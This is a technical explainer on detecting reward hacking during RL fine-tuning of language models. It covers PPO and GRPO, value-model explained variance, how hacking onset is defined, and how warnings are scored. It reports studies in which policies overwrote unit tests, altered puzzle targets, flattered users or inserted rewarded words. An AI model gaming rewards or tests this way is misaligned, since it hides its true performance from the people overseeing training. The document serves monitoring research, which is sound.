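# Value model diagnostics and other early warnings during reinforcement learning fine-tuning

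## What RL fine-tuning does and what can be measured while it runs

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. In earlier stages, the model learns to imitate text, first from a huge number of documents and then from examples of good answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the answer key of a maths problem. Lambert, in *Lecture 3* of an online course on the subject, treats the two cases as the same algorithms with a different source of reward.

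A model's behaviour can change abruptly during an RL fine-tuning run. For example, it may begin to tamper with the tests after solving programming problems honestly, or begin to finish long tasks that it had always failed. The training software logs a dozen or more numbers at every step. If some of them change before the behaviour does, the people running the training have a chance to act.

### One training step

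The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For example, the prompt might be to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The prompt comes with unit tests, which are short programs that call the function on sample lists and compare the results with the correct answers.

The step starts with the policy sampling several responses, say four, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The responses differ because each token is drawn at random. Each response is called a rollout. When the task involves running commands and editing files, a rollout is the whole episode. The tests then score each rollout, and the total reward it gets is its return. Here a rollout gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the four returns are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

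Next the algorithm turns returns into advantages. An advantage is the return minus a baseline, which is a prediction of what the return would be:

advantage = return − baseline

Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled token makes the update much less noisy without changing its average direction, as Lambert shows. The baseline helps because a return of 1 carries little information on a prompt the policy nearly always solves, but a lot on a prompt it nearly always fails.

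The last part is the update, in which the algorithm raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. It then discards the rollouts and starts again with new prompts. Real steps are larger than this example. *DeepSeekMath*, for instance, sampled 64 responses to each question.

Large updates are dangerous because the advantages are estimated from the policy that generated the rollouts, and they become less accurate as the policy moves away from it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) therefore clips the update. Once a token in a good rollout has become, typically, 20% more likely than when it was sampled, it stops contributing to the update, and a matching limit applies to tokens in bad rollouts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* on seven simulated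 robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm without any limit averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one task. Clipping applies to each batch separately, so the policy can still change a lot over hundreds of steps.

### Where the value model enters

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model or critic. At every token, the value model predicts the return from the prompt and what the policy has written so far. Suppose it predicts 0.3 at the start of our prompt. The two passing rollouts then begin with an advantage of +0.7 and the two failing ones with −0.3. Now suppose that forty tokens into the first rollout, the policy writes a step that removes duplicates before sorting, which most failed attempts omit, and the prediction rises to 0.8. Tokens after that point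 get an advantage of only +0.2, since success was already likely. (PPO implementations usually blend in the value model's later predictions too, which reduces noise but adds some bias.) After each batch, PPO also trains the value model to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the returns.

The value model adds to the memory that training needs, since it is usually about as large as the policy. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, estimates that the weights alone take roughly 56 GB in a 7-billion-parameter PPO run, which uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model.

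*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. This saves memory, and a value model that is accurate at every token is hard to train when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on each prompt and uses their mean return as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each rollout's return and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalized values are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

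| Rollout | Return | PPO advantage at the first token, if the value model predicts 0.3 | GRPO advantage, at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.7 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.7 | +1 |

GRPO is simpler and takes less compute, and Lambert calls it the go-to algorithm for RL on language models. It is less useful for monitoring because it doesn't make the token-by-token predictions that a value model makes for every rollout, so it doesn't produce those prediction errors to track.

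The group baseline can also contribute to abrupt change. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all or none of the rollouts solve a problem, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty for drift. The policy therefore learns nothing from a task that it always fails. When one rollout first succeeds, giving returns of 1, 0, 0 and 0, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so the next batch is a little more likely to contain another success. These advantages are the same whether the first success was a correct program or a trick that earned the reward.

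### Proxy reward, true quality and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that a run optimises. The true quality of a response is what the run's designers wanted that score to measure. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward without doing the intended task, and an exploit is a specific behaviour that achieves this.

A policy typically exploits a learned reward model through style. People tend to rate agreement highly, the reward model learns this pattern, and the policy can then raise its score by telling users what they want to hear. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on training from human feedback, describes this sycophancy as a prominent failure of current methods. The chapter also reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against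 one reward model and used the other only for evaluation. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out one.

Unit tests allow cruder exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding environment built around an arithmetic puzzle, in which the policy must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the expression 3 × 7 + 5 works. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

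Of eight off-the-shelf models that Khalifa and colleagues trained this way, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzle. In another experiment, they first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, then went from almost no hacking to a peak of 80–90% of rollouts. It learned to overwrite the test within the first 100 steps. A smaller model in the same family, which had learned to hack without any such examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

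Lambert describes automatically checkable rewards as ground truth that leaves a policy less to exploit. That seems right for maths problems with an answer key, where matching the key is nearly the same as being correct. It is much less accurate for code once the policy can edit the files used to grade its work.

### Why the reward curve isn't enough

The average reward is the natural metric to watch. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, part of the widely used TRL library, advises that the reward "should keep going up" if training works as intended, but it can also go up when training does not. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts pass their tests. The average reward is 0.6 whether all 60 are correct programs or 20 are correct and 40 have overwritten the tests. In the *Countdown-Code* runs with contaminated examples, the proxy reward climbed while the true reward collapsed.

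Reward hacking can be measured directly when a second, stricter evaluator is available. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes 500-step GRPO runs on programming-contest problems, with a reward based on a leaky evaluator, meaning one that a dishonest program can fool. A strict evaluator checks the same programs for auditing only, so the gap between the two pass rates directly estimates hacking. This is rarely so easy outside experiments. True quality is often a matter of opinion or takes a lot of work to judge, and a team with a strict evaluator practical enough to run on every rollout would probably have trained on it. This is why there is interest in indirect signals that require almost no extra resources.

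### What a run logs

The quantities below are the common ones. Later sections give the formulas.

| Quantity | What it measures | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mean | The average proxy reward of the step's rollouts. | PPO and GRPO |
| Reward spread | How much rewards differ, either across the whole batch or among rollouts on the same prompt. | PPO and GRPO |
| Value loss | The average squared error of the value model's predictions. | PPO only |
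| Explained variance | The share of the variation in returns that the value model's predictions account for. | PPO only |
| KL divergence | How far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. | Both, if the run keeps the starting model for comparison |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. | PPO and GRPO |
| Response length | The average number of tokens in a rollout. | PPO and GRPO |
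| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient, and so how strongly the step's rollouts push on the parameters. | PPO and GRPO |

The software and its settings determine which of these signals are reported. Hugging Face's PPO documentation lists value loss but not explained variance, while *Training Metrics*, from the RL training framework RLinf, lists both. Hugging Face's PPO trainer also reports two KL divergences, one from the starting model and one between consecutive policies. The second can stay small while the first grows large. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the penalty for drift is off by default, and KL is logged only when the penalty is on. A GRPO run with default settings therefore reports no value loss, explained variance or KL.

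Lambert gives rough healthy ranges for several of these quantities and advises reading sample outputs and tracking held-out benchmarks. A steadily rising reward is healthy, a response length that keeps growing suggests that the policy is padding its answers for reward, and an entropy that drops rapidly to zero means that the policy has collapsed onto a single kind of answer. Such ranges are good for detecting a broken optimiser, but a policy that hacks the reward smoothly could plausibly stay within most of them because the optimiser is still working correctly.

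### What to warn of, and when a warning counts as early

Two events matter here. One is the start of reward hacking, when an exploit stops being rare and spreads through the rollouts. How common it has to be is a choice of threshold, which the next section discusses. Knowing the starting model is not enough to predict when hacking will begin. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 coding runs and found that the same starting model began hacking at very different steps when the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of rollouts per prompt changed. Repeated runs of the same recipe also began hacking at different steps. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier start.

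The other event is new long-horizon behaviour, meaning the model starts to succeed at tasks that need many dependent steps, where one error can lose the whole reward. Developers usually hope for this, but they still have reason to watch for it, because the safety tests and access limits they chose for a model that couldn't finish long tasks may not suit one that can. Both events can appear in the reward curve as a flat stretch followed by a climb.

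Signals can be classified by their timing, as economists classify indicators of a recession. A leading signal moves before an event, a coincident signal moves with it, and a lagging signal moves after it. The same signal can lead one event and lag another. One example comes from the documentation for verl-omni, a library that applies GRPO to diffusion models (the kind behind most image generators). The event is saturation, the point at which most groups of rollouts get identical rewards and the policy learns nothing from them. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the average reward spread typically declines before the number of zero-spread groups jumps, which makes it a leading signal for saturation but not necessarily for hacking.

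True reward in *Countdown-Code* was closer to a coincident indicator, since Khalifa and colleagues saw honest performance deteriorate as hacking emerged. A benchmark that the team runs only every few hundred steps will often lag, however good it is, because a change won't show up until the next evaluation.

How early a warning appears is also separate from what can be learned from it. A sharp fall in entropy may come early without showing whether the policy has settled on a correct method or an exploit. Someone who finds an overwritten test file in the rollouts knows what has changed, but only after the exploit has appeared.

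## Defining the event and scoring a warning

Whether a warning is early depends on when the event begins, and reward hacking has no natural starting point. A policy may hack in one rollout in a thousand before training starts, later in one in fifty, and eventually in most of them. Researchers therefore pick a threshold rate and define the onset as the first training step at which the hacking rate reaches it. The lead time of an alarm is the onset step minus the alarm step, so it is negative when the alarm comes after the onset. The same definitions work for new long-horizon behaviour, with the success rate on long tasks in place of the hacking rate.

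Claims about lead time mean little unless they define when the failure starts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL fine-tuning, gives 30 to 100 steps as the usual warning before the reward curve "visibly breaks". Two people could place that moment 50 steps apart on the same chart, and if the model successfully hacks the reward, the curve may never break.

### Choosing an onset

The thresholds in use for deciding that a policy has learned to hack differ by a factor of 25. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied hacking in Anthropic's training environments, set theirs at more than 2% of episodes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Deng and colleagues use the step at which half of all rollouts hack, which they call t50.

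Another approach is to look for the point where proxy reward rises while judged quality falls. This requires a second measure of quality but no list of known exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained this second measure by adding a known flaw to the reward. One language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The first model's score is the clean reward, and the bonus is the gap between it and the proxy reward. They define onset as the first step where the average gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers both exceed their thresholds.

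An invented curve shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the share of rollouts that hack at step t is

H(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 200)/20))

This gives a hacking rate H(t) of 0.7% at step 100, 7.6% at step 150 and 50% at step 200. Suppose also that the policy slowly improves at the real task, so that a fraction 0.3 + 0.001t of its honest rollouts succeed. The share of all rollouts that honestly succeed is then (1 − H(t)) × (0.3 + 0.001t). This share peaks at step 139, when fewer than 5% of rollouts are hacks, but the proxy reward keeps rising after that. Now suppose an alarm goes off at step 150.

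| Definition of onset | Onset step | Lead time of an alarm at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% of rollouts hack | 123 | −27 |
| Proxy reward rises while true quality falls | 140 | −10 |
| At least 25% of rollouts hack | 179 | 29 |
| At least half of rollouts hack | 200 | 50 |

So the same alarm is 27 steps late or 50 steps early.

A low threshold makes sense for a team that wants to stop an exploit before training has reinforced it much. With 1,000 rollouts per step, a 2% rate already means 20 rewarded exploits per step. But low rates are hard to measure. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts, about half of a 2% reading is error. Sampling noise also causes false alarms. With 256 rollouts per step, a policy with a true hacking rate of 1% will exceed 2% on roughly one step in twenty. This is a good reason to smooth the curve or to require two readings in a row above the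 threshold, as Beigi and colleagues do. The t50 threshold avoids most of these problems and seems fine for comparing training recipes, but by the time it is crossed, the exploit is the policy's main way of earning reward.

The choice of thresholds matters less when hacking increases quickly. Wang and colleagues used 12 pairs of thresholds to date the onset of hacking in each of their runs. In a run where the policy learned to end health answers with a stock phrase, the 12 onsets fell within 4 steps of each other. In a run where it gradually adopted a three-part format, they spread over 142 steps, from 301 to 443. For a run like that, it's better to report the whole interval, because a single onset step would be falsely precise.

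### Runs without an onset, and differences between seeds

Some runs end before they reach the threshold. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When the word was "Tuesday", the share of stories containing it rose from 0.16% before training to 47.7% at step 100, when training ended. This run has no onset under the t50 definition, although a few more steps would probably have produced one.

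If a run ends at step 100 without reaching onset, statisticians call the observation censored, because any onset would come at some unknown later step. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for these runs. This doesn't change the median as long as more than half of the runs reach onset, but it makes the average too early.

Censoring also affects what counts as a false alarm. An alarm at step 90 of the "Tuesday" run would unreasonably count as false. One fix is to choose a window in advance, say 100 steps, and leave an alarm unscored if the run ended within that window without an onset. A team that halts training at every alarm has the same problem, because it can only find out which alarms were right by letting some runs continue.

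The onset of an exploit also varies with the random seed, the number that initialises the random choices in a run. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight recipes with ten seeds. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. A lead time from a single run is therefore weak evidence. A signal that simply rises with training time will appear to give 50 more steps of warning in a run whose exploit happens to start 50 steps later.

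Averaging over runs can hide late warnings. Beigi and colleagues report a lead of about 40 steps for a score based on questioning the policy about cheating solutions. The score passes its threshold near step 124 and sustained hacking begins near step 164, but both steps come from curves averaged over runs, so the alarm could still have come too late in some runs.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

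Lead time describes only the alarms that were right. Scoring a warning also takes three rates, here with one training run as the unit:

- Recall is the share of hacking runs in which the alarm went off before onset.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-hacking runs in which the alarm went off.
- Precision is the share of alarms that a real onset followed.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the chance that a given alarm is false. Suppose 1 run in 10 hacks, and an alarm has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Out of 100 runs, 10 hack and the alarm catches 8 of them. The other 90 don't hack, but the alarm goes off in 9 of those. That makes 17 alarms, of which 8 are right, so precision is 47%. In general, if p is the share of runs that hack,

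precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The same alarm would be right 89% of the time if half of all runs hacked, and 7% of the time if 1 in 100 did. A precision figure from an experiment designed to produce hacking therefore won't apply to ordinary training, where hacking is presumably rarer. The 10% false alarm rate is for a whole run. An alarm that checks its signal at every step has many chances to go off by accident, so its false alarm rate per check has to be far lower.

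Moving the alarm threshold trades these quantities against each other. Ecologists face the same tradeoff when predicting population collapse. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave up to 16 days of warning, but more than half of the warnings were false positives. At two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%, and the signal still detected up to 65% of real collapses.

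Evaluations should also report recall and timing together. Wang and colleagues tested several detectors on identifying the onset step from the logs of six hacking runs. A simple monitor that read three examples at each of 16 steps found nothing in three of the runs. Its errors in the other three totaled 217 steps, which doesn't show that its timing was better than that of a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet, whose errors totaled 269 steps. The monitor also placed one onset 146 steps too early, but this doesn't count as advance warning because the detectors worked from the logs of runs that had already finished.

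### Abahana's study of transitions

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) applies this kind of scoring to individual prompts rather than whole runs. It uses stored results from small policies, roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Most came from PPO runs, and others from ordinary fine-tuning on examples or from direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new ones. A learned reward model gives the proxy reward, and two judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

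Abahana compares the answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). Thirty pairs of checkpoints give 1,920 prompt-level transitions. It labels each transition by the direction in which the scores moved, with the Claude judge as the main measure of quality.

| Kind of transition | Proxy reward | Main judge's score | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 100 |
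| Reward hacking | up | down | 127 |
| Optimization collapse | down | down | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 122 |
| Conservative stagnation | no change | no change | 748 |
| Evaluator gaming | any | the two judges move in opposite directions | 75, overlapping the other kinds |

In the remaining 724 transitions, only one of the two scores moved. "Evaluator gaming" is a strong name for its criterion, since two judges can disagree even when neither is being gamed.

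The labels are easy to audit but noisy. Reward hacking (127 cases) was hardly more common than its opposite, proxy under-alignment (122), and random variation in the two scores would also produce about equal numbers of each. Even a tiny fall in the judge's score counts, and each judge rated each answer only once. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the 127 cases fell to 86. Some examples are convincing, such as a policy that began recommending an invented product called UberTax while its proxy reward rose, but many of the 127 are probably noise.

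The study's main finding is that average scores can hide failures. In 3 of 12 training settings, the scores averaged over all prompts showed no reward hacking between any two checkpoints, while individual prompts did. In one PPO run, both average scores rose between steps 200 and 500, so the transition looked healthy, but 9 of the 64 prompts fit the hacking pattern. The figure of 3 in 12 is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from 0 to 50% and one of the three settings qualifies because of a single prompt transition. The finding is still plausible because an average can rise while a minority of answers get worse.

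Abahana also tested a way to reduce hacking. In the most aggressive PPO setting, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, 37 of 256 transitions (14.5%) counted as hacking. An uncertainty-penalised version lowers the reward for answers the reward model is unsure about. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random part of its network switched off. The method then subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the four scores from the reward.

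| Setting | Hacking transitions out of 256 | Rate | 95% interval for the change from aggressive PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive PPO | 37 | 14.5% | |
| Penalised, λ = 0.1 | 29 | 11.3% | −9.0 to +2.7 percentage points |
| Penalised, λ = 0.5 | 28 | 10.9% | −9.4 to +2.3 percentage points |

Both intervals include zero, so the penalty may have had no effect. They are also probably too narrow, because they come from resampling transitions and leave out variation between seeds. Abahana calls the result directional evidence, which seems fair.

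### What a ROC-AUC of 0.821 means in practice

Abahana then trained a model to predict which transitions would be hacking, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint: the proxy reward, both judges' scores and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, drift, and the answer's length, diversity and repetition. The best version, a logistic regression, had a ROC-AUC of 0.821, meaning that it scored a random hacking transition higher than a random non-hacking one 82% of the time.

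That sounds good, but ROC-AUC takes no account of how rare hacking is. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show how this misleads people when positive cases are scarce. In Abahana's test set only 6.6% of transitions were hacking, and the model had a recall of 0.789 and a precision of 0.167. The test set was 30% of the data, or 576 transitions, which gives these counts:

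| | Model warned | Model didn't warn |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | about 30 | about 8 |
| Not hacking | about 150 | about 388 |

Five out of six warnings were false. A second model, a random forest, had nearly the same ROC-AUC (0.813), but at its default threshold it caught only about 4 of the 38 hacking cases and raised 13 false alarms. ROC-AUC alone wouldn't show that difference.

The logistic model could still be useful for deciding what to read. Of the cases it flags, 1 in 6 is a hack, compared with 1 in 15 cases picked at random. Abahana recommends using it to choose prompts and checkpoints for closer review.

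Some of the logistic model's accuracy may also be due to regression to the mean. A high earlier judge score is the model's strongest predictor of hacking, and a low earlier proxy reward also predicts it. A judge score that was high by chance will tend to fall next time, and a proxy reward that was low by chance will tend to rise, which is the combination the study labels as hacking.

### Why a random split doesn't show transfer

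Abahana randomly assigned 70% of the transitions to training and 30% to testing. Each prompt appears in 30 transitions, so nearly every test case has training cases from the same prompt and the same run. Neighbouring transitions also share an answer, since the end of one is the start of the next. In the full data, 38 of the 64 prompts fit the hacking pattern more than once, so a model that can identify a prompt from the length and scores of its answers has an advantage on the test set. It could also learn to identify the DPO and ordinary fine-tuning settings, where none of the 512 transitions were hacking. None of this would help with a new run on new prompts. Abahana acknowledges this and describes the result as discrimination within one set of data.

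Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured the size of this effect in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They trained a classifier to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. When they split data from two people at random, its error was 2%. When they trained it on one person and tested it on the other, the error was 27%. With thirty people the difference was smaller, at 2% against about 7 to 9%.

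*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* demonstrates this more directly, using recordings of brain activity from people with and without depression. The ROC-AUC was 0.9996 with a random split and 0.939 when each person's recordings were kept together. The researchers then trained a classifier only to recognise individuals and looked up the diagnosis of whoever it named. This separated the two groups perfectly, although the classifier had never seen a diagnosis. The recordings also contained real signal, so a random split doesn't make a result worthless, but it leaves no way to tell how much of the score would hold in a new case.

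*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* objects that keeping groups together, in this case by person, makes the split depend on the data, so the usual assumption that both parts follow the same distribution can fail. This is a real concern with only a handful of training runs, because the held-out run may be unusual and the estimate will be noisy. But a monitor has to work on runs it has never seen, so a noisy estimate of how it performs on a new run is more useful than a precise estimate from runs it has already seen in part.

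### Tests for a proposed signal

The first requirement is to hold out whole runs. Researchers should fix the signal's formula and alarm threshold on one set of runs, then score the signal on runs that contributed no data, preferably ones with a different exploit. If someone picks the threshold after looking at the curves, the signal will nearly always show some lead time.

An evaluation also needs several seeds, with results reported for each run rather than as one average curve. Estimating recall precisely takes more runs than most studies can manage. If an alarm catches 8 of 10 hacking runs, the 95% interval for its true recall is roughly 49% to 94%.

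The evaluation should also include control runs, in which the policy improves at the task without hacking. Ideally, these would use the same tasks with the loophole closed. Drift, response length and entropy can all change when a policy is learning normally, so a change before onset proves little by itself. An alarm that goes off at step 100 of every run has perfect recall for later onsets, but it is useless because it also goes off in runs without hacking. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs of an abrupt change but never undergo one. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability rose before every known financial crash it examined, but it also found seven strong rises that were not followed by a crash.

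Studies of reward hacking often don't test their detectors on runs without hacking. Wang and colleagues had two settings in which hacking never emerged, but they scored their detectors only on the six runs where it did, so their comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. Even a detector that raises no false alarms in 10 control runs could have a true false-alarm rate of about 26%.

Finally, the signal has to beat reading sampled outputs. If a share h of rollouts hack, the chance of finding at least one hack among n random rollouts is 1 − (1 − h)^n. At step 150 on the invented curve, where 7.6% of rollouts hack, someone who reads 50 rollouts has a 98% chance of seeing the exploit, assuming they would recognise it. At step 100 the chance is about 28%, so an indirect signal has more to add there. Beigi and colleagues ran a version of this test by comparing checkpoints with similar current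 hacking rates. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts hacked, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37% for those with a high score and 5% for those with a low score.

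## Computing explained variance and reading the value model

A value model learns from the policy's earlier rollouts to predict returns. When the policy finds a new way to earn reward, the old predictions should be wrong for a while, and that error might give early warning. Explained variance (EV) is the standard measure of how good the predictions are. But EV also depends on the mix of prompts, the position in the response and the overall pass rate, so it can fall when nothing is wrong with the value model and rise after a run has collapsed.

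### The formula

For a batch of rollouts with returns G and predictions V̂,

EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

Var(G) is the variance of the returns, and Var(G − V̂) is the variance that remains after subtracting the predictions. EV is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than a constant. It has no lower limit. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a value model on maths problems, and its EV rose from −32 to about 0.55 over the first 800 steps.

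Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, break EV into parts, which makes it much easier to interpret. Let V be the policy's true average return from a given point in a response. With pass/fail rewards, V is the chance that the rollout will pass. Each return is V plus some luck, ε, and each prediction is V plus some error, δ:

G = V + ε

V̂ = V + δ

Three variances follow from this.

| Term | Definition | Meaning |
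|---|---|---|
| P_B | Var(V) | How much the true chance of success differs across the batch |
| R | The average variance of G around V | Luck in sampling the rest of the response, which no model can predict |
| P_A | Var(δ) | How much the value model's error differs across the batch |

The luck averages to zero at every point in a response, so it is uncorrelated with V, and the variance of the returns is a simple sum:

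Var(G) = P_B + R

Subtracting the prediction cancels V and leaves G − V̂ = ε − δ. If the error is independent of the luck, the variances add again:

Var(G − V̂) = R + P_A

Substituting both into the definition gives

EV = 1 − (R + P_A) / (P_B + R) = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

The independence assumption is safe if the value model made its predictions before training on these returns. If the software computes EV after the update, the value model may have partly memorised which rollouts were lucky, which would make EV too high. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which describes a method for training models that use tools, avoids this problem by computing EV on held-out rollouts every 50 steps.

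EV is positive when P_A is smaller than P_B. A constant prediction has P_A equal to P_B, so its EV is 0. A perfect value model has P_A = 0, so its EV is P_B / (P_B + R), which is below 1 whenever returns are partly random. An EV of 0.5 could therefore mean a nearly perfect value model on one task and a poor one on another.

### Pooled, per prompt and by position

The same value model can get very different EVs depending on which rollouts and tokens go into the calculation.

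When explained variance (EV) is pooled over all the rollouts in a step, a value model can get a high EV by predicting which prompts are hard, without using anything the policy wrote.

Computing explained variance (EV) within a single prompt removes the credit a value model gets for predicting which prompts are harder. At the first token, all rollouts on a prompt are identical, so the value model makes the same prediction for each and EV is exactly 0, however good the model is. Later in the response the rollouts differ, and EV within the prompt measures how well the model's predictions distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

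EV also changes with token position. Var(G) is fixed for a given set of rollouts, but its split between P_B and R shifts as the policy generates tokens. Much of the outcome still depends on chance at the start of a response, but almost none does once the policy has written its answer, so a perfect value model would then have an EV close to 1.

Li and colleagues measured how far these views can differ. They cut 1,024 maths rollouts at various lengths and had the value model score the unfinished text. The ROC-AUC columns show how often the model ranked a successful rollout above a failed one, where 0.5 is chance.

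| Tokens visible | Share of prediction variance that lies between problems | ROC-AUC, all problems pooled | ROC-AUC within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.6% | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 98.2% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 95.5% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 90.5% | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, the value model looked excellent on pooled data but performed at about chance level when comparing attempts at the same problem. The within-problem figures come from at most 46 problems, because the comparison requires at least one success and one failure on each problem.

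The value model's predictions don't always improve later in the response. *VinePPO* (2024) compares PPO's value model with estimates from extra rollouts sampled at intermediate steps. The value model's errors grew at later reasoning steps, possibly because early steps look more like the training data. For most of training, it was also close to chance at picking the best next step. A team can check its own run by computing EV separately for, say, the first, middle and last thirds of each response.

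It's also worth checking how the software weights tokens. If it pools every token, a 4,000-token rollout counts 40 times as much as a 100-token one. Li and colleagues' final value model had an explained variance of about 0.55 in the training log and 0.70 when they tested its last-token predictions on other rollouts. Earlier tokens probably account for at least part of the difference, because more of the outcome still depends on chance at that point.

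### A worked example

Suppose half the rollouts in a batch are on easy prompts, which the policy passes 90% of the time, and half are on hard prompts, which it passes 10% of the time. The value model makes its predictions at the end of the prompt. The overall pass rate is 0.5, so Var(G) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true pass rates are 0.4 above and below the average, so P_B = 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 0.09 for R. A perfect value model predicts 0.9 and 0.1, so its EV is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

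Now the policy finds a behaviour that always earns the reward, and uses it in half of its rollouts on every prompt. The other half are unchanged. The pass rate becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on easy prompts and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on hard prompts.

| | Before | After, with the old predictions | After, with perfect new predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rates | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.95 and 0.55 |
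| Predictions | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.95 and 0.55 |
| P_B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.1475 | 0.1475 |
| P_A | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| **EV** | **0.64** | **0** | **0.21** |
| Average error (return minus prediction) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1475 |

The old predictions now have an EV of exactly 0. Retraining the value model only raises EV to 0.21, because the new behaviour has made the prompts more alike and there is less to predict. So EV would stay low even after the value model had caught up, and someone might wrongly conclude that the value model was broken.

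Every entry in the table would be the same whether the policy had learned to overwrite the tests or learned a real technique that solves any of these problems. EV is computed only from returns and predictions, and the return is 1 in both cases.

EV also isn't affected by the average error, because a variance doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount. The old predictions are too low by 0.25 on average, and EV doesn't show this. If the new behaviour had instead raised both pass rates by 0.05, the old predictions would have kept P_A at 0. The average of return minus prediction is easy to compute and should be logged separately.

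Li and colleagues' value model had this problem. Between steps 200 and 300 of its training, its EV improved from 0.46 to 0.52. The model was predicting a probability, but over the same steps the share of its predictions outside the range from 0 to 1 rose from 4% to 56%. Someone watching only EV would have thought the predictions were simply getting better.

### How early could EV move?

In the example, half of all rollouts show the behaviour, so a warning at that point would come late. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

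| Share of rollouts with the new behaviour | EV, old predictions | EV, perfect new predictions | Average error, old predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 75% | −0.73 | 0.09 | 0.375 |

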